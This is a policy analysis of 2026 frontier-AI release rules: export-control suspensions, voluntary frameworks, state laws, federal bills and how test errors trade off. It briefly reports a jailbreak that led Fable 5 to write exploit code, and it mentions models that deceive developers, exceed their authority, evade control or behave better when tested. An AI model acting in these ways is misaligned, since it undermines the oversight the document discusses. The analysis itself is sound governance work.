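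Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits, which begin in 2028, will let outsiders regularly check whether a company follows its own documents, but a company with a release schedule like Anthropic's in 2026 could release and replace several models between audits.

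The Illinois audits will also need qualified auditors. In October 2026, California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### The federal order of June 2

President Trump's June executive order creates a way for AI developers to give the government early access to their models, but doesn't require them to. The order, published in the Federal Register, gives agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and an accompanying voluntary framework. The order provides only for tests of hacking ability. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get the model, and help choose those partners.

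The 30-day period was reportedly 90 days in earlier drafts, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The firm also points out that the order sets no deadline for officials to answer a developer. Because the record is classified and there is no published standard, a company would have little chance of contesting the answer.

Another clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The clause limits only what officials may do under the order, not their powers under other laws, so it doesn't guarantee that the government won't block a release. As Wilson Sonsini notes, it doesn't mention export controls, for which a model with advanced hacking skills would be a strong candidate.

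### How the government stopped Mythos and Fable

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used those controls against Anthropic. On June 9, the company had released Fable 5 to the public. It had also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners who defend computer systems.

Before Fable's release, the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that narrower jailbreaks were possible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

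Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one, a way of prompting Fable 5 that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on June 12 Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day (Fortune, 2026).

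The letter gave no details of the security concern. It cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a rule for goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

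Both grounds were open to challenge. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The letter treated remote use of the model as an export, although three opinions the department had issued since 2009 suggested that it was not. A bill in Congress would have given the department the power to control remote access, which implies that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked it. A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

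The department often uses private letters to require licences for particular exports, such as chips that might end up in Chinese weapons programmes. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says this letter was unprecedented in its breadth, since it covered every foreigner in the world. It adds that because the letter singled out Anthropic, some people suspected the real reason was the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

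Accounts still differ on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Public reports summarized by Mayer Brown say it opened up the model's full hacking ability, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks. Anthropic's first statement described a few minor flaws that were already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on June 30, also acknowledged the exploit code, but reported that all eight other models the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In effect, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave no uplift over models anyone could already use. That is a good argument if the evidence is as the company describes it, but the government has not published its own account.

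On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

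Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached terms to the release. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. No testing law contains these continuing obligations, which Anthropic accepted under the threat of another shutdown.

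Testing played a larger part in the models' return than in their removal. Official pre-launch tests had not stopped the release, and a private company's discovery led to the ban. Anthropic then had a specific fault to fix and CAISI had something specific to check, but nobody had said in advance what result would be good enough. Other developers learned that a jailbreak could get a product banned, but not how serious the jailbreak would have to be.

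The intervention's speed is a point in its favour, because a formal hearing could have taken weeks, and even three days on the market would have been too long if the jailbreak had been as serious as some reports suggested. Anthropic wants the government to block releases only through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases across the industry, because no developer knows how to prevent every such jailbreak.

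### A request to delay GPT-5.6

In the same month, the administration held back an OpenAI model without issuing an order. Two White House offices, one in charge of cyber policy and the other of science policy, asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

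OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and had expected to stagger its release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer. On June 26 the company gave the model to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The general release followed on July 9. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration and praised the government's technical abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

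The reported reason for the request was security, and there is no public record of GPT-5.6 failing a test. OpenAI's own assessment put the model's hacking ability below the "critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. The company was free to refuse, but the government had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier, which probably made the request harder to refuse than an ordinary one. OpenAI objected to making this sort of process the long-term default, saying it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and from people who defend computer systems.

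### The framework nobody outside can read

The framework from the June order was supposed to replace these improvised arrangements. The administration completed it by the August deadline, and on August 4 officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Nolan, the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework.

The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework. In Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that the framework being unclassified didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. People outside the process therefore don't know which partners get early access, whether they include any foreign governments, or what happens if testers find something alarming on day 29. California, by contrast, requires developers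 to publish their frameworks.

*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by secret, voluntary rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's September *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress can't sensibly write its own rules for frontier models without seeing the ones the administration already uses.

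### The September accord

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on September 29 is public and fits on one page. It describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment of the same controls.
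4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and oversees the response.

Unlike the June order, the accord extends beyond hacking. It names biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that get into technical systems in unintended ways, but not nuclear or radiological threats.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the document, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, no penalties and no agency to supervise it. It also contains no technical standards for what an auditor must test. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended, and so could report that every control worked without judging whether the model was safe to release.

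Besides hiring their auditors, the companies are to set up the internal teams and announce a process for introducing the controls by December 31. According to CNA, they will "aim" to have their board committees meet by January 31, 2027, when the minimum internal standards are due. A company that misses any of these dates will face embarrassment at most, and only if outsiders find out, since the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit reports.

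Rivals that set safety standards together, as the signatories plan to, risk violating competition law. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A statute could remove some of that legal risk by requiring the coordination. According to CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, the accord states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

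### Britain's position

Britain has no law that requires developers to test frontier models or to wait for test results before release, so UK AISI can test the models only if developers agree.

The June suspension exposed another weakness in this arrangement, which is that the US government could block testing of a model even if British law required it. The directive barred every foreign national from Fable and Mythos, which on its face included the British officials who had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Some European lawmakers drew a similar lesson and called the American power a "kill switch", according to Sobhan.

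### The rules compared

| Regime | Who it covers | Tests and outside checks | What the public sees | If a developer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Models with systemic risk, presumed above $10^{25}$ operations | Developer assesses four risks before release, usually with outside evaluators | Summaries, where necessary | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, and the Commission can restrict the model |
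| California SB 53 | Models above $10^{26}$ operations, mainly from developers with revenue over $500 million | Developer follows its own framework | Framework, and a report on each new model | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developer follows its own framework | Framework | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
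| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Annual outside audits from 2028 | Framework | No automatic bar on release |
| US June order and August framework | Models that the NSA's director judges highly skilled at hacking | Up to 30 days of voluntary government access | The order, but not the framework or the threshold | No penalty under the order |
| US accord | Six companies | Internal controls and an outside auditor | The one-page accord | No penalty |
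| US export controls, as in June 2026 | Models that the Commerce Department names | None in advance | Whatever the company or the press reveals | Loss of access for all foreign nationals |
| United Kingdom | Developers that agree to take part | UK AISI tests by agreement | Findings that UK AISI chooses to publish | No penalty |

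## Writing a law that makes release depend on testing

No US law in force makes a developer wait for anyone outside the company to approve a model's release. Five proposals for US federal law would go at least part of the way:

- S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would let a Commerce Department official forbid a release. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced it in December 2024.
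- S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is the Hawley–Blumenthal bill for compulsory testing at the Energy Department.
- Senator Mark Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would give the National Security Agency (NSA) each covered model three weeks before release.
- H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines published frameworks and licensed auditors with emergency orders.
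- Anthropic's draft would let only a federal judge suspend a model. The company had been showing it to lawmakers privately, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, from October.

None of these bills is law. S. 5616 lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and the current bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Their texts are still worth comparing because anyone writing a release condition faces the same choices, and some of the clauses would not do what their sponsors seem to have wanted.

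### Which developers and models the law covers

Computing power is the easiest trigger to write. S. 5616, S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act all start at more than $10^{26}$ operations, so a developer knows whether the law applies before anyone has tested the model. But a trigger this high misses small specialist models. President Biden's 2023 order partly avoided this problem by setting a lower trigger for biology models. S. 5616 expressly includes models designed for biology, chemistry or nuclear work, but only if they too exceed $10^{26}$ operations.

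S. 5616 also applies only to a type of model that "is accessible to users in the United States", but its main duties come before release, when nobody outside the company can use the model. A developer could therefore argue that the law doesn't yet apply to its new model. A court might well reject that argument, but writing "is or will be accessible" would prevent it.

Other proposals add financial thresholds to spare small companies. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as large if it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past 36 months, and as very large if it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, argues that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic's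 published framework, the basis for its draft bill, would cover companies that develop very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Warner's bill instead uses capability as the trigger, covering any model that shows, or that someone could modify to show, high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, economic security, or public health or safety. A new board at NIST would work out which tests establish that. This trigger is the most closely tied to the danger itself, but a developer can't know whether it has to submit a model until somebody has tested it. The modification clause could also cover almost any strong model.

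Suppose Northgate trained its model with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and over the past three years it has taken in $200 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI. S. 5616 and S. 2938 would apply. Under the FRONTIER Act, Northgate would be a large developer, so it would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor, but it would not need an assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), as very large developers do. Anthropic's framework would probably not cover Northgate, because Northgate spends only about $500 million a year. If Northgate had used $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, only Warner's bill could apply.

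Any computing threshold written into a statute also goes out of date. If training became three times as efficient each year, a model that needs $10^{26}$ operations today would need about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ in two years, and the law would no longer cover it. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update. S. 5616 would have the Commerce Department recommend changes to Congress at least every two years. The FRONTIER Act lets an official raise its thresholds but not lower them, which protects small companies but does nothing about small dangerous models. A drafter could avoid much of this by requiring a cheap screening test above a low computing threshold, and a full evaluation only for models that score high on that test.

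### Which harms count

S. 5616 covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and bars officials from requiring its evaluation for anything else. Officials could test how well a model hacks but could not require a test of whether it deceives its developer or exceeds its authority. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over faults of that kind, and S. 5616 would have given the government no grounds to block its release.

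S. 2938 is much broader. Besides loss of control and use by foreign adversaries, its definition of an adverse incident includes serious erosion of civil liberties and competition. The Energy Department would also have to help Congress judge whether AI systems could escape human oversight or threaten humanity's existence, and draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization. This breadth does little harm in S. 2938, because the bill lets nobody block a release. A law that lets officials block releases needs to define harms more narrowly, because "erosion of competition" would give them a reason to block nearly any model from a big company.

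S. 5616 handles the baseline unusually well. An official would set it by measuring what a person could do without any covered frontier model. Northgate therefore could not make its new model's uplift look small by comparing it with last year's model, if that model was also above the threshold.

The FRONTIER Act is less clear on this point. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't use that exclusion by showing that a rival's model gives the same answer, which was roughly Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 in June. But the main definition counts help with a weapon only if it "is not publicly available", and doesn't exclude other models as a public source. A developer could argue that a rival's chatbot makes the help public. Congress would do better to settle this in the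 text than to leave it to a judge after an emergency order.

Anthropic's draft has the shortest list of dangers that would allow the government to act. According to CNA, the list covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. It would apparently not cover a model that helped someone make nerve gas or a dirty bomb.

### What the developer hands over

Under S. 5616, the government designs the evaluation and the rubric for judging it, but the developer runs the test and submits the results. This requires fewer government testers and lets the weights stay with the developer. It also leaves the developer in charge of elicitation, so a dangerous model could look safe if the developer made little effort to draw out its capabilities. Officials can demand more material if they review the model, and they would probably need to whenever a result looked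 surprisingly good.

S. 2938 lets the Energy Department demand a model's code, training data, weights and details of how it was built. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would set up a similar programme. Warner's bill goes further in one respect, by requiring the developer to provide the weights and the software needed to run them even if the government doesn't ask. The government could then test the model properly, but it would hold a copy of every covered model, and those copies would be valuable to thieves.

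In contrast, an IVO under the FRONTIER Act would go to the developer, so the weights would not have to move. Very large developers would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the IVO would report any limits on that access.

Warner's bill offers the most on secure testing. It would have the NSA run a test-bed where federal agencies, independent experts and companies could examine a model before release. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, could see what the model would do to their own systems. That would be useful, but every extra group of users adds people who could leak something. The bill asks for "a secure environment" without defining one. None of these proposals' testing rules require the isolation and live monitoring that testers adopted after the failures of July 2026. S. 5616 calls for cybersecurity standards to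 protect weights, but a test site could meet them and still let an agent reach the internet.

### Taking part is not the same as passing

Under S. 2938, nobody may release a covered model without taking part in the programme and handing over what the department requests. The department then gives the developer a formal report on the risks it found. If the report shows that the model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the developer has still complied and may release it.

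Warner's bill is similar. The NSA gets access, and its findings go into security guidance that the bill calls voluntary. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer publishes its own assessment, and a very large developer also receives a report from its IVO. The IVO judges whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk and can recommend corrections, but an unfavourable report doesn't by itself stop a release.

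Only S. 5616 makes an official decide whether the developer has done enough. The Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety may forbid release after finding "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security. Even this bill sets no numerical pass mark. The official would have a year to write the rubric, and whoever wrote it would decide how much uplift is too much.

A duty to take part still has some value. MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, argues in its favourable analysis of the bill, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), that disclosure before release would give the government knowledge it now lacks and build the technical capacity for stronger rules. In line with this plan, the bill would require the Energy Department to send Congress a recommendation for permanent oversight, based on the test data, within 360 days. The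 programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In the meantime, though, the government could learn that a model was dangerous and have no power under the bill to stop it.

### A model ready on 1 March

Suppose Northgate finishes its model on 1 March and plans to release it on 1 April. The proposals would treat it very differently.

| Proposal | What Northgate must do first | Can it release on 1 April? |
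|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | Run the government's evaluation and send the results with a notice | Unclear while a review is under way, and not if an official has refused |
| S. 2938 | Take part in the programme and hand over what the department requests | Yes, if it has complied, whatever the results |
| Warner's bill | Register the model and give the NSA access by 11 March | Yes, whatever the NSA finds |
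| FRONTIER Act | Publish its report by the time of release | Yes, unless the Commerce Secretary has issued an emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft | Test the model and report on it | Yes, unless a judge has suspended the model |

Under S. 5616, the official may start a review after receiving Northgate's notice and must finish it within 90 days of accepting the notice. If the official accepts it on 1 March, the period ends on 29 or 30 May, depending on whether the first day counts. The official then has five days to tell Northgate the result, so the answer could come as late as 4 June. An official who misses the five-day deadline loses the power to forbid release on the basis of that review.

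The bill sets no deadline for accepting a notice, so a slow office could delay the start of the 90 days. It also doesn't expressly bar release during the review, only the release of a model that the official has already prohibited. Northgate could therefore argue that it may launch on 1 April and stop in June if it loses. The Commerce Department could probably close this gap with regulations on timing, which the bill allows. A better text would forbid release until an official approves it or a fixed number of days has passed, and would start the count when the developer submits a complete file.

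S. 2938 sets no timetable. Northgate must "participate", but the bill doesn't define when participation is complete. If handing over the requested files is enough, Northgate might be ready within days. If it has to wait for the department to finish testing, it could wait indefinitely. The ambiguity matters because the fine is at least $1 million a day. That minimum is about 73% of daily revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, and less than 1% for one with $50 billion.

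Warner's bill is the easiest to plan around. The deadline for giving the NSA access is 21 calendar days before release, so Northgate would have ten days after finishing the model to provide it and would not have to delay the launch. If it missed the deadline, it would have seven days after a warning to withdraw the model and provide access. Otherwise it would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the NSA's guidance. The penalty clause is muddled, because a company in breach could stop the fine only by obtaining guidance that the bill calls voluntary and that only the NSA can issue.

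### Who can refuse, and who hears the appeal

If the official refused Northgate's model on 4 June, S. 5616 would require an explanation. Northgate could ask the same office for a second review, which could take until 2 September, or appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who would also have 90 days. If it lost the second review and then appealed, the process could last until early December, eight months after the planned launch. Both routes stay within the Commerce Department. The bill doesn't provide for an appeal to a court, but Northgate could probably sue under general administrative law. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

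The FRONTIER Act's procedure is much more detailed, but it begins only when a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Commerce Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, without a warning if the danger is too urgent to give one. Suppose Northgate receives an order on 1 April. It has until 11 April to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence, and a decision is due within 30 days of the request. The order expires after 45 days, on 16 May, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order. A final order requires written findings and lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.

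Northgate could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. But until there was a final order, courts could review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. The Secretary could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days and then let the order lapse, apparently without a judge ever deciding whether it was justified. The 45 days would be two and a half times as long as the June suspension of Anthropic's models. The Secretary could repeat the order only if the facts were materially different.

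Anthropic's draft reverses the sequence by requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge in Washington before anyone could suspend a model. This would better protect developers from a bad decision, but it could delay the response to a real emergency by days, and the judge would have to assess technical evidence quickly. In a post on X quoted by CNA, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

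Both texts would stop the rest of the government from bypassing this procedure. Under the FRONTIER Act, even the President would have to use it to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and any other order would be unenforceable. The export-control letter that shut down Fable and Mythos would have been hard to defend under such a rule. Still, a future administration might give a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

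The two representatives behind the FRONTIER Act had left the power to issue emergency orders out of their earlier proposal, a discussion draft from June 2026. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists no such orders. The draft would have applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, required all of them to hire IVOs, and authorized $100 million a year for CAISI.

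### The case for making developers wait

Delaying a model's release gives testers a chance to find a dangerous capability before the public has it. Senator Richard Blumenthal argues that AI companies have rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic due diligence, according to Biometric Update. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also wants the government to have the power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

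A legal wait also eases the competitive pressure on a cautious company. Northgate's managers released their model on schedule because a rival was launching the following week. If the rival had also been required to wait, they would have had less to lose by delaying release to fix the filter. Developers' leaders seem to feel this pressure. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Each of them could have slowed down alone, but would have risked losing customers to the other three. A US law would ease the pressure only among companies that sell in the United States, and it could not make a Chinese laboratory wait before releasing a model elsewhere.

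In June 2026, the government stopped two models and delayed a third without any testing law, so officials can already block releases when they want to. This further strengthens the case for a statute, which would at least make them name the danger, explain the evidence and meet a deadline.

### Delay, cost, politics and weak measurements

The most obvious drawback is delay. A developer can fit a 21-day wait into its launch plans, but a 90-day review of every version would be harder to plan around. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos in about five months of 2026, and under S. 5616 each could still have been under review when the next was nearly ready. President Trump wrote in September that strongly implemented regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN. That exaggerates the effect of a 21-day wait more than that of a 90-day review. Delay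 can also reduce safety, as OpenAI argued over GPT-5.6, because people who defend computer systems have to wait for better tools.

Shorter reviews for small updates would help. The FRONTIER Act requires a new report only for a new model or a "substantial modification", and officials would define that term. S. 5616 has no exception for smaller changes, and it counts anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer. A hospital software company that fine-tuned an approved model might therefore have to repeat the whole evaluation.

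Small companies would also find a fixed cost harder to bear. A $5 million evaluation would take a tenth of the annual revenue of a company earning $50 million but 0.01% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, makes a similar argument about conflicting state laws, which he thinks cost smaller businesses most. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Schruers wants safety rules without unnecessary barriers to development. The sponsors of S. 5616 declared that new rules should not keep out new companies, but they did not exempt small developers. In practice, few small companies can afford to train a model with $10^{26}$ operations. The government could pay for the first evaluation, which would be safer than exempting a small company with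 a dangerous model.

Political misuse is a more serious objection. An official who can refuse a release can also hint that approval would come faster if the company changed its chatbot's political answers or dropped a lawsuit. Anthropic had reason to worry about this when it wrote its draft, after the Pentagon ban and the June suspension of its models. Written reasons and a court hearing make abuse harder, but a company that needs approval again in three months may be afraid to sue. The risk also depends on who appoints the official. S. 5616 would require the Senate to confirm the official who reviews models. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary alone appoint its new Under Secretary, and would give the Secretary, a member of the President's cabinet, the power to issue emergency orders.

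The last major objection is that officials would base decisions on poor measurements. The largest laboratory trial of biological uplift could not rule out that models doubled novices' chances of success, and METR remained unsure how to interpret much of the evidence on AI research even with access to a company's internal data. A rubric written in 2027 might be a poor fit for the models of 2028. Schruers has warned that an overly restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

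Supporters of S. 2938 can answer that governments should require the tests first and set a pass mark once they have data. This is a good answer for loss of control, where nobody yet knows which score would be safe, but a weaker one for CBRN weapons, where testers have clearer tasks and a comparison group. A law could let an official block the release of a model that gives strong, repeatable help with a known weapon. For loss of control, it could require only access, disclosure and a short wait before release.

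### Drugs and nuclear reactors

People often compare a release condition with drug approval. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until it proves to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. If the FDA is slow to decide, the drug stays off the market. S. 5616 seems to do the opposite, because a developer may release its model unless an official acts in time. The FRONTIER Act's standard for IVOs, that expected benefits should outweigh catastrophic risk, is closer to how the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its side effects.

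The comparison with drug approval has limits. A standard drug review takes most of a year, which companies can accept partly because patents protect them from copies for years afterwards, but a frontier model may have a serious rival within months. Drug trials can measure whether patients recover from a particular illness, while a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to test. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, which a drug can't do.

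Nuclear licensing is closer in one way, because regulators are trying to prevent a rare disaster that they can't stage as a test. An operator needs a licence before running a reactor, and inspectors keep checking it for as long as it runs. But a reactor's design changes slowly and the plant stays in one place, so a review that takes years can still be accurate when the reactor starts up. Continuing inspection may be the more useful part of the nuclear model for AI. The FRONTIER Act requires a version of this. An IVO must report on a very large developer at least every six months and warn within seven days if an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

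### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act is the most active of these proposals, but it is changing. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 after splitting their 269-page June draft into 11 bills. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan published a summary of a rewritten version on November 19, but the full text was still not public ten days later. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

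The main change concerns state laws. The July text would stop states from setting their own requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The rewrite would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast, and would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Like the July text, Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, although the company wrote in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law.

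Other members of Congress want to go further than a test before release. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would instead make developers keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Such an order could limit the damage from a model whose dangers testing had missed, but it would come too late to prevent the first incident. Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act, which is separate from his earlier proposal for mandatory reviews, is milder and would have NIST write standards for the secure use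 of AI agents.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and many of them promised action on AI. They will hold 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. His administration has opposed much milder rules. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it told Utah's Senate in February that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's transparency bill, which then died there. That bill required safety plans and incident reports from large developers but set no conditions on release.

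## How a binding test can reach the wrong decision

If Congress let an official block a model for failing a test, the official could mistakenly pass a dangerous model or block a safe one. A better test reduces both kinds of mistake, but with any given test, the official can make fewer of one kind only by accepting more of the other.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose developers submit 100 models, 5 of which exceed the legal limit. The test catches 80% of those 5 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 95. On average, officials would flag 4 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so only about 30% of the flagged models would be dangerous. One dangerous model would pass and go on sale.

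Most of the flags are false alarms because dangerous models are rare in this example. If 20 of the 100 were dangerous, the same test would flag 16 of them along with 8 safe models, and it would pass the other 4 dangerous ones. As models become more capable and a larger share of them are dangerous, a flag from the same test is more likely to be right and a pass is more likely to be wrong.

Officials can make the test stricter by flagging models on weaker signs of danger. The table shows what might happen if 5 in 100 models are dangerous.

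| Threshold | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (catches 60%, wrongly flags 3%) | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Middle (catches 80%, wrongly flags 10%) | 4 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Strict (catches 96%, wrongly flags 30%) | 4.8 | 0.2 | 28.5 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one stops 0.8 more dangerous models and blocks 19 more safe ones, or about 24 safe models for each dangerous one. The strict threshold is therefore worth choosing only if releasing a dangerous model is at least about 24 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Someone who thinks it is 10 times as bad should choose the middle threshold, and someone who thinks it is 100 times as bad should choose the strict one.

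Scientists' estimates of the error rates can't settle how many delayed products are worth one avoided disaster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly notes that people differ in which error they are more willing to tolerate when setting the thresholds that trigger audits. Lobbying can also affect the choice indirectly. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that lobbying apparently helped cut the voluntary federal review from 90 days to 30, which leaves testers less time to find a problem.

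Anthropic faced the same trade-off with Fable 5's filters. According to the company, it deliberately set them to block some requests that were probably harmless, with a much larger safety margin than for any earlier model. As a result, the filters missed fewer dangerous requests but frustrated more ordinary users.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a block was a mistake. After the June shutdown of Fable and Mythos, cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. But a US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first fixes inadequate (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). There was also a reason to be strict because, as Lawfare explains, a universal jailbreak would have given every Fable user the abilities that Anthropic was reserving for a few defenders.

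A law can reduce the harm from both errors by allowing limited release. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies before lifting its controls completely. If the model is safe, some people benefit from it in the meantime, and if it is dangerous, fewer people can misuse it. The organizations with access still have to keep it secure.

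### Tests that stop too early

Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. If a score is still rising when a test ends, the AI Security Institute treats it as a lower bound on what the model can do.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much test results depend on inference compute. The researchers gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly.

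| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Higher limit | Average gain |
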